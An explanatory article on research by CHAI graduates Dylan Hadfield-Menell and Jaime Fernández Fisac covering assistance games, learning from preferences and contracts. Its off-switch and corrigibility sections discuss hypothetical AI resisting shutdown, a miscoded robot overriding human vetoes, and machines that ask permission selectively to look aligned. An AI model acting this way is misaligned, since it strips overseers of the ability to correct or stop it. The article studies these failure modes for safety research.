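# Graduates of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI who became professors: Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT and Jaime Fernández Fisac at Princeton

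## Who left Berkeley for faculty posts, and the theory they took with them

The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016 to work on the alignment problem, which is how to build AI systems that pursue what people actually want. Designers commonly give an AI system a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, and the system tries to make that number as large as possible. But people are bad at writing down what they want. CHAI's early doctoral students helped develop a different design, in which the machine starts out unsure of the goal and learns it from the person it is helping.

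Two of those students became professors. Jaime Fernández Fisac joined Princeton as an assistant professor of electrical engineering in summer 2020, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell started at MIT in July 2021. CHAI announced both appointments and Rohin Shah's move to DeepMind in one notice. Hadfield-Menell's advisers were Russell, the roboticist Anca Dragan, and Pieter Abbeel, who works on robot learning. His thesis, which CHAI lists as *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem*, takes its title from economics, where a principal, such as an employer, must get an agent to act in the principal's interest. Fisac came from control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems. He did his work on assistance under Dragan and the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths, and spent time at the self-driving company Waymo before joining Princeton.

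Hadfield-Menell and Fisac are two of only three professors among the fifteen former PhD students listed in CHAI's *Our People*. The third, Dorsa Sadigh of Stanford, belongs to an earlier cohort and finished her doctorate in 2017, barely a year after CHAI opened. Some entries are out of date. Hadfield-Menell is still listed as someone who "will be starting" at MIT in 2021, and Daniel Filan appears both as a research manager and as a current student. The list is still a useful guide to where people ended up, in some cases after a postdoc or another job. Shah and Michael Dennis went to Google DeepMind, Olivia Watkins and Sam Toyer to OpenAI, and Smitha Milli to Meta. Lawrence Chan joined METR, which evaluates AI models. Adam Gleave founded the safety research group FAR AI, where Vael Gates also works, and Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety. Filan went to MATS, a training program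 for alignment researchers, and Thanard Kurutach to the self-driving company Cruise. Thomas Krendl Gilbert became chief executive of the company Hortus AI.

Two former CHAI postdocs also became professors, Karthika Mohan at Oregon State and Erdem Biyik at the University of Southern California. Andreea Bobu and Andrea Bajcsy earned their doctorates in the same Berkeley circle, but CHAI's alumni list does not include them. Bobu is now at MIT, working on how robots learn what people want, and Bajcsy works on robot safety at Carnegie Mellon.

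### The assistance game

Inverse reinforcement learning was the older way for a machine to learn a goal from a person. The machine watches someone act, assumes that the person acts well and as if alone, and works out which reward function would explain the behavior. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found two flaws in this method. The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot that watches people in the morning might learn to seek coffee for itself, so it has to maximize the human's reward rather than adopt the human's desires as its own. The second is more serious. Someone who makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor teacher. A better teacher would explain the steps, show where the spare coffee is, and let the robot try even if the first cup is bad, but a machine that expects only efficient behavior cannot make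 sense of these actions.

So they put both parties into a single game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Researchers now usually call the general form an assistance game. It consists of:

- a set of world states S, which both players observe;
- a set of actions for the human, A^H, and another for the robot, A^R;
- a transition rule T, giving the probability of each next state from the current state and the two actions;
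- a set Θ of possible goals, one of which, θ, is the human's, and only the human sees it;
- a reward R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), the same number for both players;
- a starting distribution P₀ over states and goals, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected total reward. The robot keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible goal, and updates it as the human acts. The shared reward leads the human to teach and the robot to learn, though the definition requires neither.

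A toy example from the paper shows the incentive. A human wants office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ, which is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. A human acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that assumes the human is acting alone would infer from the two staples only that θ is below 0.5. If all values were equally likely at the start, its average estimate would now be 0.25, and it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the human. If the human had made one of each, the robot would have estimated θ at 0.5 and made 50 of each, worth 50, so the human would have given up 0.02 on the first move and gained 4.1 on the second.

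By the same arithmetic, the human should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55), whereas a person acting alone would do so only at exactly 0.5. This is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, because a robot that assumes its user acts as an expert gives the user a reason not to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 randomly drawn goals, and the robot learned more from demonstrations planned to teach it than from expert ones. They acknowledged that the optimal pair of policies requires the human and robot to agree on their strategies in advance, which nobody can arrange with real users.

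The next year the group applied the same idea to the people who write reward functions. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, describes an engineer who expects her robot to meet grass and dirt, and writes a reward that favors dirt paths without considering lava. A robot that takes her reward literally will drive straight through any lava it meets. The robot in the paper treats the reward as evidence about her goal, and infers which goals would have made it a sensible reward for the places she had in mind. Because those places had no lava, her reward is equally consistent with goals that penalize lava and goals that ignore it. The robot therefore stays uncertain about lava, and a cautious planner goes around it.

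### The off-switch game

Russell often explains why a machine might resist shutdown by saying "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The machine needs no survival instinct, since almost any goal is easier to reach while it is running. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether uncertainty about the goal removes this motive. Their robot moves first and has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch the robot off.

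Suppose a robot can take an action that is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Waiting for the human's decision yields 6 on average, because a human who never errs allows the good action and stops the bad one. The difference of 4 is the expected harm that the human's veto prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

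Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong call with probability e, in either direction, waiting yields 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10, which comes to 6 − 10e. That beats acting at once only while e is below 0.4. How much error the robot should put up with depends on how sure it already is:

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a faultless human | Error rate below which waiting wins |
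|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | none |

In the last row the robot gains nothing by deferring, and if the human errs at all it does better to ignore the switch. Sometimes that is the right design. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which had better not offer the toddler a big red button. (The fixed error rate here is a simplification. The paper's human errs more often when little is at stake.)

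Designers also can't fix the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with too little confidence keeps handing decisions back and achieves little. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance. A robot that is too certain about an irrational human has less reason to defer, but too little certainty makes it inefficient.

### Does the deference last?

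The robot is supposed to move down that table as it learns. The more certain it becomes, the less reason it has to wait. This does no harm if the robot is becoming certain of the truth, but critics of CHAI's approach focus on the case where it becomes certain of something false.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a game in which a robot may have a programming error. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. In one case out of ten, the robot's reward function has a wrong sign, so it computes +54 when the true value is −50. The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, because it computes the value as either 2 or 54, and both are better than 1. The outcome is therefore −50 one time in twenty, which lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5.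 Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the expected value is negative.

Adding an off switch changes nothing, because this robot treats an order to shut down only as evidence about which of the two goals the human has, and shutting down does not look worthwhile under either goal. If the designers instead hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown order, the human can ask for the safe action and press the button if the robot does anything else, for an expected value of 0.9. Even this fails in a variant where the robot can take a route that avoids the button. Carey did not dispute the off-switch theorem, but it assumes that the robot reasons from a correct model, and an off switch is mainly useful when something in the model is wrong. He wanted obedience to depend on one small module that engineers can verify, so that it would survive errors elsewhere in the system. Researchers call a system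 corrigible if it stays open to correction or shutdown, and on Carey's analysis uncertainty alone does not make a machine corrigible.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment group that supported Carey's research, makes a broader argument, which it calls "fully updated deference". A machine has reason to let people switch it off while they know something about the goal that it does not. But a capable machine could instead avoid shutdown, keep studying people until it has nothing useful left to learn, and then act on the result. Judged by the goal it expects to arrive at, this is better than being off. Because the machine can foresee this, it has a motive to resist shutdown before it has finished learning. If its rule for learning from people is flawed, it will arrive at a wrong goal and protect that goal as strongly as if someone had programmed it in from the start.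 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues came close to granting MIRI's point in 2016, when they listed among their model's limits the possibility that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needed and only then decide.

Russell replied in an exchange with MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, which the blog Astral Codex Ten published in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He argued that the disaster requires a machine certain of a terrible goal, which can happen only if its designers initially gave the true goal a probability of zero. A machine that starts with broad beliefs about what the goal might be asks permission and acts cautiously while it learns. He added that continuing to observe is also an action, so unless the machine is sure that observing is harmless, it has reason to propose it and let the human refuse. Even if the designers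 ruled out the exact goal but included one that was 0.1% different, he argued, people would still get at least 99.9% of what they could have had, probably far more than they would manage unaided.

Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence worth gathering, which can happen well before it is certain. He thinks any learning rule that people now know how to state would settle on values far from human ones. If someone did find a rule that works, nobody would need to switch the resulting machine off, but it still wouldn't let anyone switch it off.

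The two sides disagree about whether a machine can end up with a wrong picture of what people want that can't be corrected. Carey's example counts against Russell's 99.9% figure, at least as general reassurance, because one wrong sign barely changes the code but greatly changes the outcome. Russell's appeal to a broad starting belief is sounder, but it makes the off switch only as reliable as that belief, and mistakes in the belief are one reason people would want an off switch.

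CHAI researchers have found further gaps. Gleave, one of the fifteen alumni, worked with Freedman on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022), which examines what happens when the game lasts more than one round or asking the human carries a penalty. They point out that a robot that shuts down loses chances to learn and act in future rounds. A later result is more surprising because the human is perfectly rational. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, let the human and the assistant each see only part of the situation. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the assistant knows which of the two its code fits. Matching code is worth 3 on the old system and 5 on the new. The wrong code crashes the old system, which is worth −5, and fails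 gently on the new one, which is worth −1.

If the assistant always asks, the person does best to approve on the new system and refuse on the old, for an average of 1. If the assistant runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code, the average rises to 1.75. Under the best joint strategy, the assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even though the person makes no mistakes. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less.

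Others have stopped relying on uncertainty to produce deference. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes deference a separate objective with strict priority over the task, alongside others such as truthfulness and keeping the off switch within human reach.

### Computing a solution

All of this assumes that someone can work out the best pair of policies. The 2016 CIRL paper proved that any such game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which a single decision-maker cannot see the whole state. This simplifies the problem because the robot needs to remember only its belief about the goal. But the planner must choose a rule for the human that specifies what she would do under every possible goal. With three actions and six goals, there are 3⁶ = 729 such rules, and each can be combined with any of the robot's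 actions. The number of rules grows exponentially with the number of goals, and exact methods for POMDPs already scale badly with the number of actions.

In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fisac and Hadfield-Menell, with Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), changed the Bellman update, the step in which a planner works backward from the end and computes the value of acting now from the values of what can follow. At each step, the planner already has the robot's response to every possible human action. Because the human knows her own goal, the planner can calculate her best action for each goal directly instead of searching over all the rules she might follow. It then searches only over the robot's actions, and the solution is still optimal. The method also works without assuming that the human is perfectly rational, as long as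 the model makes the probability of each of her actions depend on its value to her.

They tested it on a cooking game in which the robot does not know which recipe the human has in mind. With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 394.5 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four or more recipes, the standard method ran out of memory at 16 gigabytes, while the new one handled six recipes in about 0.3 seconds. In a good solution to one larger game, a human who wants soup reaches for the tomatoes, while one who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn, because choosing an ingredient common to both dishes would not show the robot which one she wants. The robot correctly infers from the pause that she wants the sandwich. Fisac calls this pragmatic-pedagogic reasoning, in which the person acts partly to teach and the machine interprets her actions that way. A robot using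 ordinary inverse reinforcement learning prepared the wrong dish up to half the time.

Malik and colleagues acknowledged that a kitchen with six recipes is far simpler than human values at large. Later work at Berkeley handled much larger problems by giving up exact solutions. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals where earlier studies had fewer than 20. A neural network predicts the human's actions and the rewards, and a search procedure uses those predictions to plan. Working with a simulated builder, the assistant cut the builder's actions from 200 to 158 and raised the finished share of the house from 71% to 80%. However, it learns the best response to a fixed model of the human, so it accounts for the human adjusting her behavior to how the robot will interpret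 it only to the extent that the model does. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) still judge that exact solutions require too much computation to find while a robot is running, except in one special class of games that they solve.

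## Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT: learning goals and preferences

Hadfield-Menell started the Algorithmic Alignment Group, part of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), when he arrived at the university in 2021. The group says its purpose is to find better concepts, algorithms and policies for making AI safe and socially beneficial. Hadfield-Menell now lists its subjects as the internals of AI models, robust learning from human feedback, and the structures society needs to oversee AI. Of these, learning from human feedback is the closest to his work at Berkeley. MIT promoted him to associate professor in July 2025 (MIT EECS, *Department of EECS announces 2025 promotions and appointments*, 2025).

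AI2050, a program of the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, partly funds the group and gave Hadfield-Menell an early career fellowship in 2022. According to AI2050's profile *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, he proposed to build systems that manage uncertainty about rewards and adapt the "support" of the reward distribution, meaning the range of goals they treat as possible. This bears on the dispute between Russell and Yudkowsky, because Russell's reassurance depends on the true goal being in that range from the start. The grant supported two of the group's 2025 papers, one on inferring goals from conversation and one on keeping minority preferences in a model's answers.

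The Algorithmic Alignment Group's publication list, *Research*, includes papers by students Stephen Casper, Andreas Haupt, Rachel Ma, Stewart Slocum and Rui-Jie Yew. Casper is an author on more of the papers than any other student. Phillip Christoffersen, another of Hadfield-Menell's doctoral students, works on reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error from rewards. Julian Yocum was a master's student in the MIT group in 2023 and 2024, according to his *CV*, then began a PhD at CHAI under Russell, where he studies how neural networks represent the world.

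### What happens to the things a designer leaves out

Hadfield-Menell worked on incomplete goals before he left Berkeley. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied when optimizing a proxy objective causes harm. A proxy objective is a measurable stand-in that leaves out some of what people want. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. The designer gives the system a proxy that includes only J of the L attributes. The system then changes the world step by step, pushing the proxy toward its highest attainable value.

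Suppose a video site affects two attributes, watch time x and well-being y, and that x + y cannot exceed 4. People's utility is 10 − 2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ, so each extra unit of either attribute is worth half as much as the one before. Either attribute can go below zero. Well-being starts high and watch time low, and the designer programs the site to maximize watch time.

| Watch time | Well-being | Utility |
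|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8.94 |
| 2 | 2 | 9.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 8.94 |
| 6 | −2 | 5.98 |
| 8 | −4 | −6.00 |
| 10 | −6 | −54.00 |

The proxy works well at first, so someone who checked the site early would conclude that it was a good proxy. The decline begins only after the two attributes are in balance, and then it speeds up.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that such a decline is inevitable under certain conditions. The main one is that, for every level of utility, the set of states that are both feasible and at least that good is compact. Loosely, a state pushed far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or bad. The video site meets this condition because of its diminishing returns. If utility were x + y, every unit of watch time would make up for a lost unit of well-being, and the site could trade one for the other forever without doing harm.

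The theorem also requires that an omitted attribute be able to fall far enough. If well-being could never drop below 0, the site would stop at the third row of the table, with people no worse off than at the start. But where the main condition holds and the floor is low enough, utility eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the designer picked and whatever algorithm the system runs. In the paper's example, a content recommender affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and using any two of them as the proxy ends badly.

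One remedy is to make the system hold every unlisted attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. On the video site this is safe but useless, since watch time can grow only if well-being falls. The remedy is also hard to implement, because the system would have to avoid changing many attributes that nobody has listed.

Another remedy is for the human to check at regular intervals and reset the proxy to whatever matters most at that moment. At the start, a little more watch time is worth 16 times as much as the same amount of well-being, so watch time is the right proxy. When both are at 2, they are worth the same, and the human should stop the system because it has reached the best possible state. This works only if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often the human checks. If the system might destroy well-being for almost no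 extra watch time, switching it off immediately gives the best guarantee. With more attributes, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine the remedies. The human repeatedly names the attributes that currently matter most and least, the system trades between them while holding the rest fixed, and the process converges on the best feasible state.

Later researchers cite the paper mainly for its warning about strong optimization. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups it with work on limiting a system's optimization power. The earlier paper's stronger remedies depend on a person who keeps correcting the goal. She must notice what matters now, even though she could not write it all down beforehand, and she must be able to intervene, which raises the off-switch problem again.

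### Goals that change during a conversation

In CIRL the human has one fixed goal from a set that the designer can write out in advance. People talking to a chatbot rarely behave like this. Someone shopping for a cake may begin with "buy cake ingredients", settle on a vanilla cake for 12, mention only when asked that it must contain no dairy, and bring up brands later still. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), by Ma, Qu and colleagues including Bobu and Hadfield-Menell, extends the theory to cover such conversations. An earlier version was titled *Open-Universe Assistance Games*, after the framework the paper introduces.

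They replace CIRL's single goal θ with a set of goals, which is part of the game's state. Both the number of goals and their content can change at each step. The rule for how the world changes now also covers how the set changes, and the reward is the number of active goals that the current state satisfies. In the cake example, the assistant assigns probabilities to possible sets of goals, asks questions or adds items to the cart, and drops a goal once the cart satisfies it. The reward is crude because it gives a dairy allergy the same weight as a favorite brand of flour.

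Nobody can calculate exact beliefs over everything a person might say she wants. Ma and colleagues therefore built an approximate method, GOOD (GOals from Open-ended Dialogue), in which language models do each part of the job:

1. After each exchange, a model writes new candidate lists of goals, with at most eight entries each. They can include goals that the user has only hinted at. A default entry stands for "something else".
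2. A model removes lists that have become irrelevant, unsafe or repetitive.
3. A model compares pairs of lists and picks the one that better fits the conversation. To save money it compares only 30% of the possible pairs.
4. The assistant acts on the lists it is confident about and asks the user about the others.

The third step produces the probabilities. A list gets two win points for beating a rival and two loss points for losing to one. In a tie, each list gets one win point if they seem equally likely and one loss point if they seem equally unlikely. Adding one point to each total gives α for wins and β for losses, and the estimated win rate is α/(α + β). The assistant acts on a list when its estimated win rate is at least 0.85 and the variance is at most 0.02. Three straight wins are enough, since they give 7/8, or 0.875, but a list with one loss needs eight wins. A simpler version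 of GOOD skips the comparisons and asks a model which list is most likely.

A list can have a high win rate against its rivals and still be wrong. Ma and colleagues tested the ranking step on 30 multiple-choice questions, putting four rewordings of each of the five answers on the list of candidates. Pairwise comparison chose a correct one every time, while asking a model directly succeeded 56% to 63% of the time. When a model had to write the candidates itself, pairwise comparison was right 33% of the time, compared with 37% for a model that answered from the full text. Ranking seems to work well when the right goal is on the list, but getting it there is harder. An open-ended set of goals therefore makes Russell's condition easier to meet but does not guarantee it, because a goal that the language model never writes down gets probability only through the vague default entry.

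The full tests covered grocery shopping, a simulated household robot, and coding, including writing new Python functions and fixing real bugs reported on GitHub. A language model played the users, based on written profiles such as a marketing manager with a nut allergy who likes lemon drizzle cake. It was instructed not to reveal the user's preferences too quickly. One baseline gave the assistant the whole conversation and another gave it a summary, but neither kept an explicit list of goals. In every domain, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat the baselines on the finished task, at a somewhat higher cost per round. The gaps were larger for the robot and coding tasks than for groceries, where many different carts would be acceptable. But Ma and colleagues tried seven configurations of GOOD and only one model setting for the baselines, so comparing the best of the seven with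 the baselines favors their method.

Language models also did most of the scoring. To check their scores, Ma and colleagues recruited people online to rate the results of a smaller experiment that used an older model.

| Task and method | Human score (%) | Language model's score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grocery cart, full conversation | 65.1 | 76.2 |
| Grocery cart, GOOD with pairwise comparison | 74.8 | 81.6 |
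| Grocery cart, GOOD with direct prompting | 76.8 | 83.8 |
| Robot actions, full conversation | 43.8 | 29.1 |
| Robot actions, GOOD with pairwise comparison | 63.5 | 75.9 |
| Robot actions, GOOD with direct prompting | 61.9 | 48.1 |

People preferred both versions of GOOD to the baseline, which is the best evidence that tracking goals helps. But they saw almost no difference between the two versions, while the language model strongly favored pairwise comparison on the robot task. The reported correlations between human and machine scores, 0.99 for groceries and 0.85 for the robot, are weaker evidence than they look, because each can be reproduced from just the three averages in the table. Ma and colleagues don't claim that GOOD finds the best behavior or that its beliefs converge to the truth.

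### Planning and proof at Berkeley

Researchers at CHAI have worked on the parts of the problem that GOOD leaves to a language model. In the Minecraft game that Laidlaw and colleagues built, each goal is a complete blueprint that stays fixed while the human builds, and the assistant has to act before it knows the blueprint. They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which had to learn both to guess the house and to act on its guesses from one noisy reward. Most early guesses were wrong and lost points, so the assistant learned to build very little. Even with extra help in training, it completed only about 7% of the house. AssistanceZero, which keeps the guessing and the acting separate, built 27%.

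Training such an assistant also requires a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions and compared eight models of their behavior. Models that assumed people pursue their goals nearly optimally predicted behavior poorly, and training with models that combined imitation of the recordings with planning produced the best assistants. Real players gave the assistant an average helpfulness rating of 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for one trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. Players were impressed that after they broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant removed the rest.

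Laidlaw and colleagues also sketched how to train chatbots this way. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. As long as the assistant could not fool the judge, it would have a reason to ask questions and less reason to fool the user, since fooling the user would not earn it the reward.

Neither GOOD nor AssistanceZero has a guarantee. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) provides one for a simpler game repeated for T rounds. In each round, the human acts once on her current preference and the assistant responds once. They share no language at first, so the human's actions must both earn reward and serve as signals.

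They measure success by "assistance regret", the gap between what the pair earned and a chosen fraction of what the best fixed pair of policies, picked in hindsight, would have earned. Their algorithms run efficiently and shrink the average gap per round toward zero when the fraction is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. They proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. Total regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4), so halving the average gap takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the human and assistant agree beforehand on a code for signaling changes of policy, total regret grows roughly as √T, and halving the average gap takes about four times as many rounds.

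The proof relies on diminishing returns. An assistant's policy is a menu with one response for each human action, and the human picks the entry that suits her current preference. Each addition to the menu helps less when the menu is already good. Mathematicians have efficient approximation methods for problems with this structure.

However, the guarantee holds only if the human also follows a learning algorithm and the assistant sees the reward after each round. The human's preferences may change, but not in response to anything the assistant does. In the cake conversation, the assistant's questions help shape what the shopper wants, so the theorem does not apply to the case GOOD was built for.

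### When people disagree

A chatbot company usually trains one model for millions of people who want different things. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the model to give answers that people rate highly. Hadfield-Menell's group surveyed the limits of RLHF in 2023. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) showed why RLHF makes a model's answers so uniform.

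RLHF includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving too far from the original model. If a share p of raters prefer an answer, the best policy gives it a probability proportional to the original model's probability times p^(1/β). In practice β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1. Suppose 80% of people prefer one answer and 20% another, and the original model favors neither. With β at 0.1, the odds in favor of the majority's answer become 4¹⁰, about a million to one, so the model gives that answer 99.9999% of the time. In the same way, raters' slight preference for certain words or for one approach to a geometry problem can become a fixed habit in the model.

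The penalty, known as the KL divergence, keeps the model close to the original and also rewards variety, with a single weight, β, controlling both. Developers set this weight low so that the model can learn from the ratings, which leaves very little reward for variety. Slocum and colleagues' method, Soft Preference Learning, gives variety its own weight, α. The exponent on p becomes 1/α, so at α = 1 the odds return to four to one, matching the raters. Setting α equal to β gives ordinary RLHF.

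They tested the method on versions of Mistral-7B, a small open language model. When asked repeatedly for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a relative, a conventionally trained model kept using the same doctor's name and the same family relationship. The usual fix is to raise the temperature, which makes each successive word more random, but this soon produced gibberish. Soft Preference Learning varies whole answers, and its output stayed readable. On all nine pairs of measures they tried, it balanced variety and quality better than raising the temperature did.

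The extra variety also helped on the hardest problems in a grade-school math set, where the new method beat standard training by 10% when each was allowed 128 attempts. The new method needed only 84 attempts to match what standard training achieved in 128. Standard training did better on easy and medium problems, because the most likely approach to those is usually right. The new method also made the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions a better guide to whether its answers were correct.

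Full proportional representation remains mostly theoretical. Quality falls as α rises, and Slocum and colleagues found that the method works best somewhere between the standard setting and α = 1. Their sample stories came from a model with α at twice β. If β is 0.1, the majority's answer in the 80–20 case is still 1,024 times as likely as the minority's. Some tilt toward the majority may be useful. In one of the datasets they used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that is probably error. Training on the ratings alone cannot separate a careless rating from a sincere minority view, and the right value of α depends on which is more common. The method also doesn't find out which view the current user holds, whereas in an assistance game the model would ask her.

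### Bobu's lab and the robot's vocabulary

Andreea Bobu, a co-author of the GOOD paper, works on an earlier step, making sure a robot can describe a situation in terms that match a person's. She joined MIT's aeronautics and astronautics department as an assistant professor in 2024. Her Berkeley thesis, written under Dragan, was *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*. A representation is the set of features a robot uses to describe its task. If a robot arm tracks the height of a coffee cup but not its distance from a laptop, correction can't teach it to keep the coffee away from the laptop, because it can't represent that preference.

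Bobu began working on this problem with Bajcsy, Fisac and Dragan at Berkeley. Their 2018 and 2019 papers dealt with cases where a person's demonstrations or physical corrections do not fit any objective the robot can represent. She then studied how people can teach robots the missing features directly. At MIT she runs the Collaborative Learning and Autonomy Research Lab. According to MIT CSAIL's page *Andreea Bobu*, the lab's aims include helping people and robots quickly arrive at a shared representation of a task through interaction. Recent projects use language to choose which details of a scene a robot should attend to, or combine spoken instructions with physical corrections to teach a self-driving car its passenger's preferences.

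## Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT: contracts, audits and AI policy

An assistance game has one person, one machine and one goal. According to his biography at Tech Policy Press, Hadfield-Menell also studies groups of AI systems and society's oversight of machine learning. He began moving toward these larger subjects before he left Berkeley. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compared a reward function to an employment contract. Gillian Hadfield was then a professor of law and economics at the University of Southern California, and Hadfield-Menell listed both OpenAI and CHAI among his affiliations.

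### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

Nobody can write a complete contract, which would fix what a worker receives for every action in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but neither side means for the seller to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or for the buyer to pay for rotten peas. People who draft contracts can't foresee everything, thinking through unlikely cases costs money, and courts can't enforce terms about facts they can't verify. People who design reward functions face much the same limits. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore called wrong reward functions "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

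Economists have developed ways to deal with incomplete contracts, and some of them apply to AI. A school can measure test scores more easily than creative problem-solving. If it pays teachers by test scores, they will neglect the rest, so a fixed salary may work better. A designer who can reward a self-driving car for speed, but not reliably for courtesy to other drivers, may likewise do best to reward speed only weakly. Economics also suggests a way to spot a machine with the wrong goal. A badly aligned machine loses more from human intervention than a well-aligned one, so a machine's willingness to ask for human input could be a sign that its goal is right. Counting the requests would not be enough, because a machine could ask only about decisions on which it expects the human to agree.

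The paper's main argument comes from law. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and is rewarded only for moving them. When a vase of water is later placed in its path, the robot knocks it over. A human mover hired on the same terms would walk around the vase, because courts and custom add a term to her contract that neither party wrote down. She knows that her employer could charge her for the vase or fire her, that her reputation might suffer, and that she would feel ashamed.

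A designer can't program in the missing term in advance because it depends on the circumstances. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, breaking the vase doesn't matter, unless it is a sacred object and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted machines that could work out what a given community would condemn and count that expected condemnation against an action. They considered this a separate problem from learning preferences, because a group's norms can't be reduced to what each member wants.

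Today's language models can often predict that a homeowner would object to a broken vase. It is harder to make a model act on that prediction when it is rewarded for moving boxes, and the 2018 paper proposed a research agenda for this problem rather than an algorithm. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) still described the implications of incomplete contracts for language models as underexplored.

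Hadfield-Menell's 2021 thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, combined the contract analogy with his work on assistance. Two of its results show where assistance can fail. In the first, a robot takes orders from a human and can improve on her performance only by sometimes disobeying. If its model leaves out something she cares about, it never stops making mistakes. In the second, the human is still learning which of several options is best, and her choices serve as a code that tells the robot what she has found. The pair can learn as well as possible if they share the code, but the results can be arbitrarily bad if the robot decodes her choices by a different rule. People get most of their shared codes from language and custom, which the two-player game takes for granted.

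The thesis also notes a problem that better algorithms would not solve. Even if engineers could define "good" engagement for a social media platform, regulators would still have to get companies to adopt the definition, and someone would have to decide who writes it.

### Contracts between machines

At MIT, Hadfield-Menell first applied contracts to groups of AI agents. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) studied agents that each pursue their own reward and can agree to binding payments before they act. Their simplest case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. Under the contract, any player who defects pays the other 1.5.

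| Choices of players A and B | Rewards without the contract | Rewards with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| A cooperates, B defects | −3, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 0, −3 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Both defect | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

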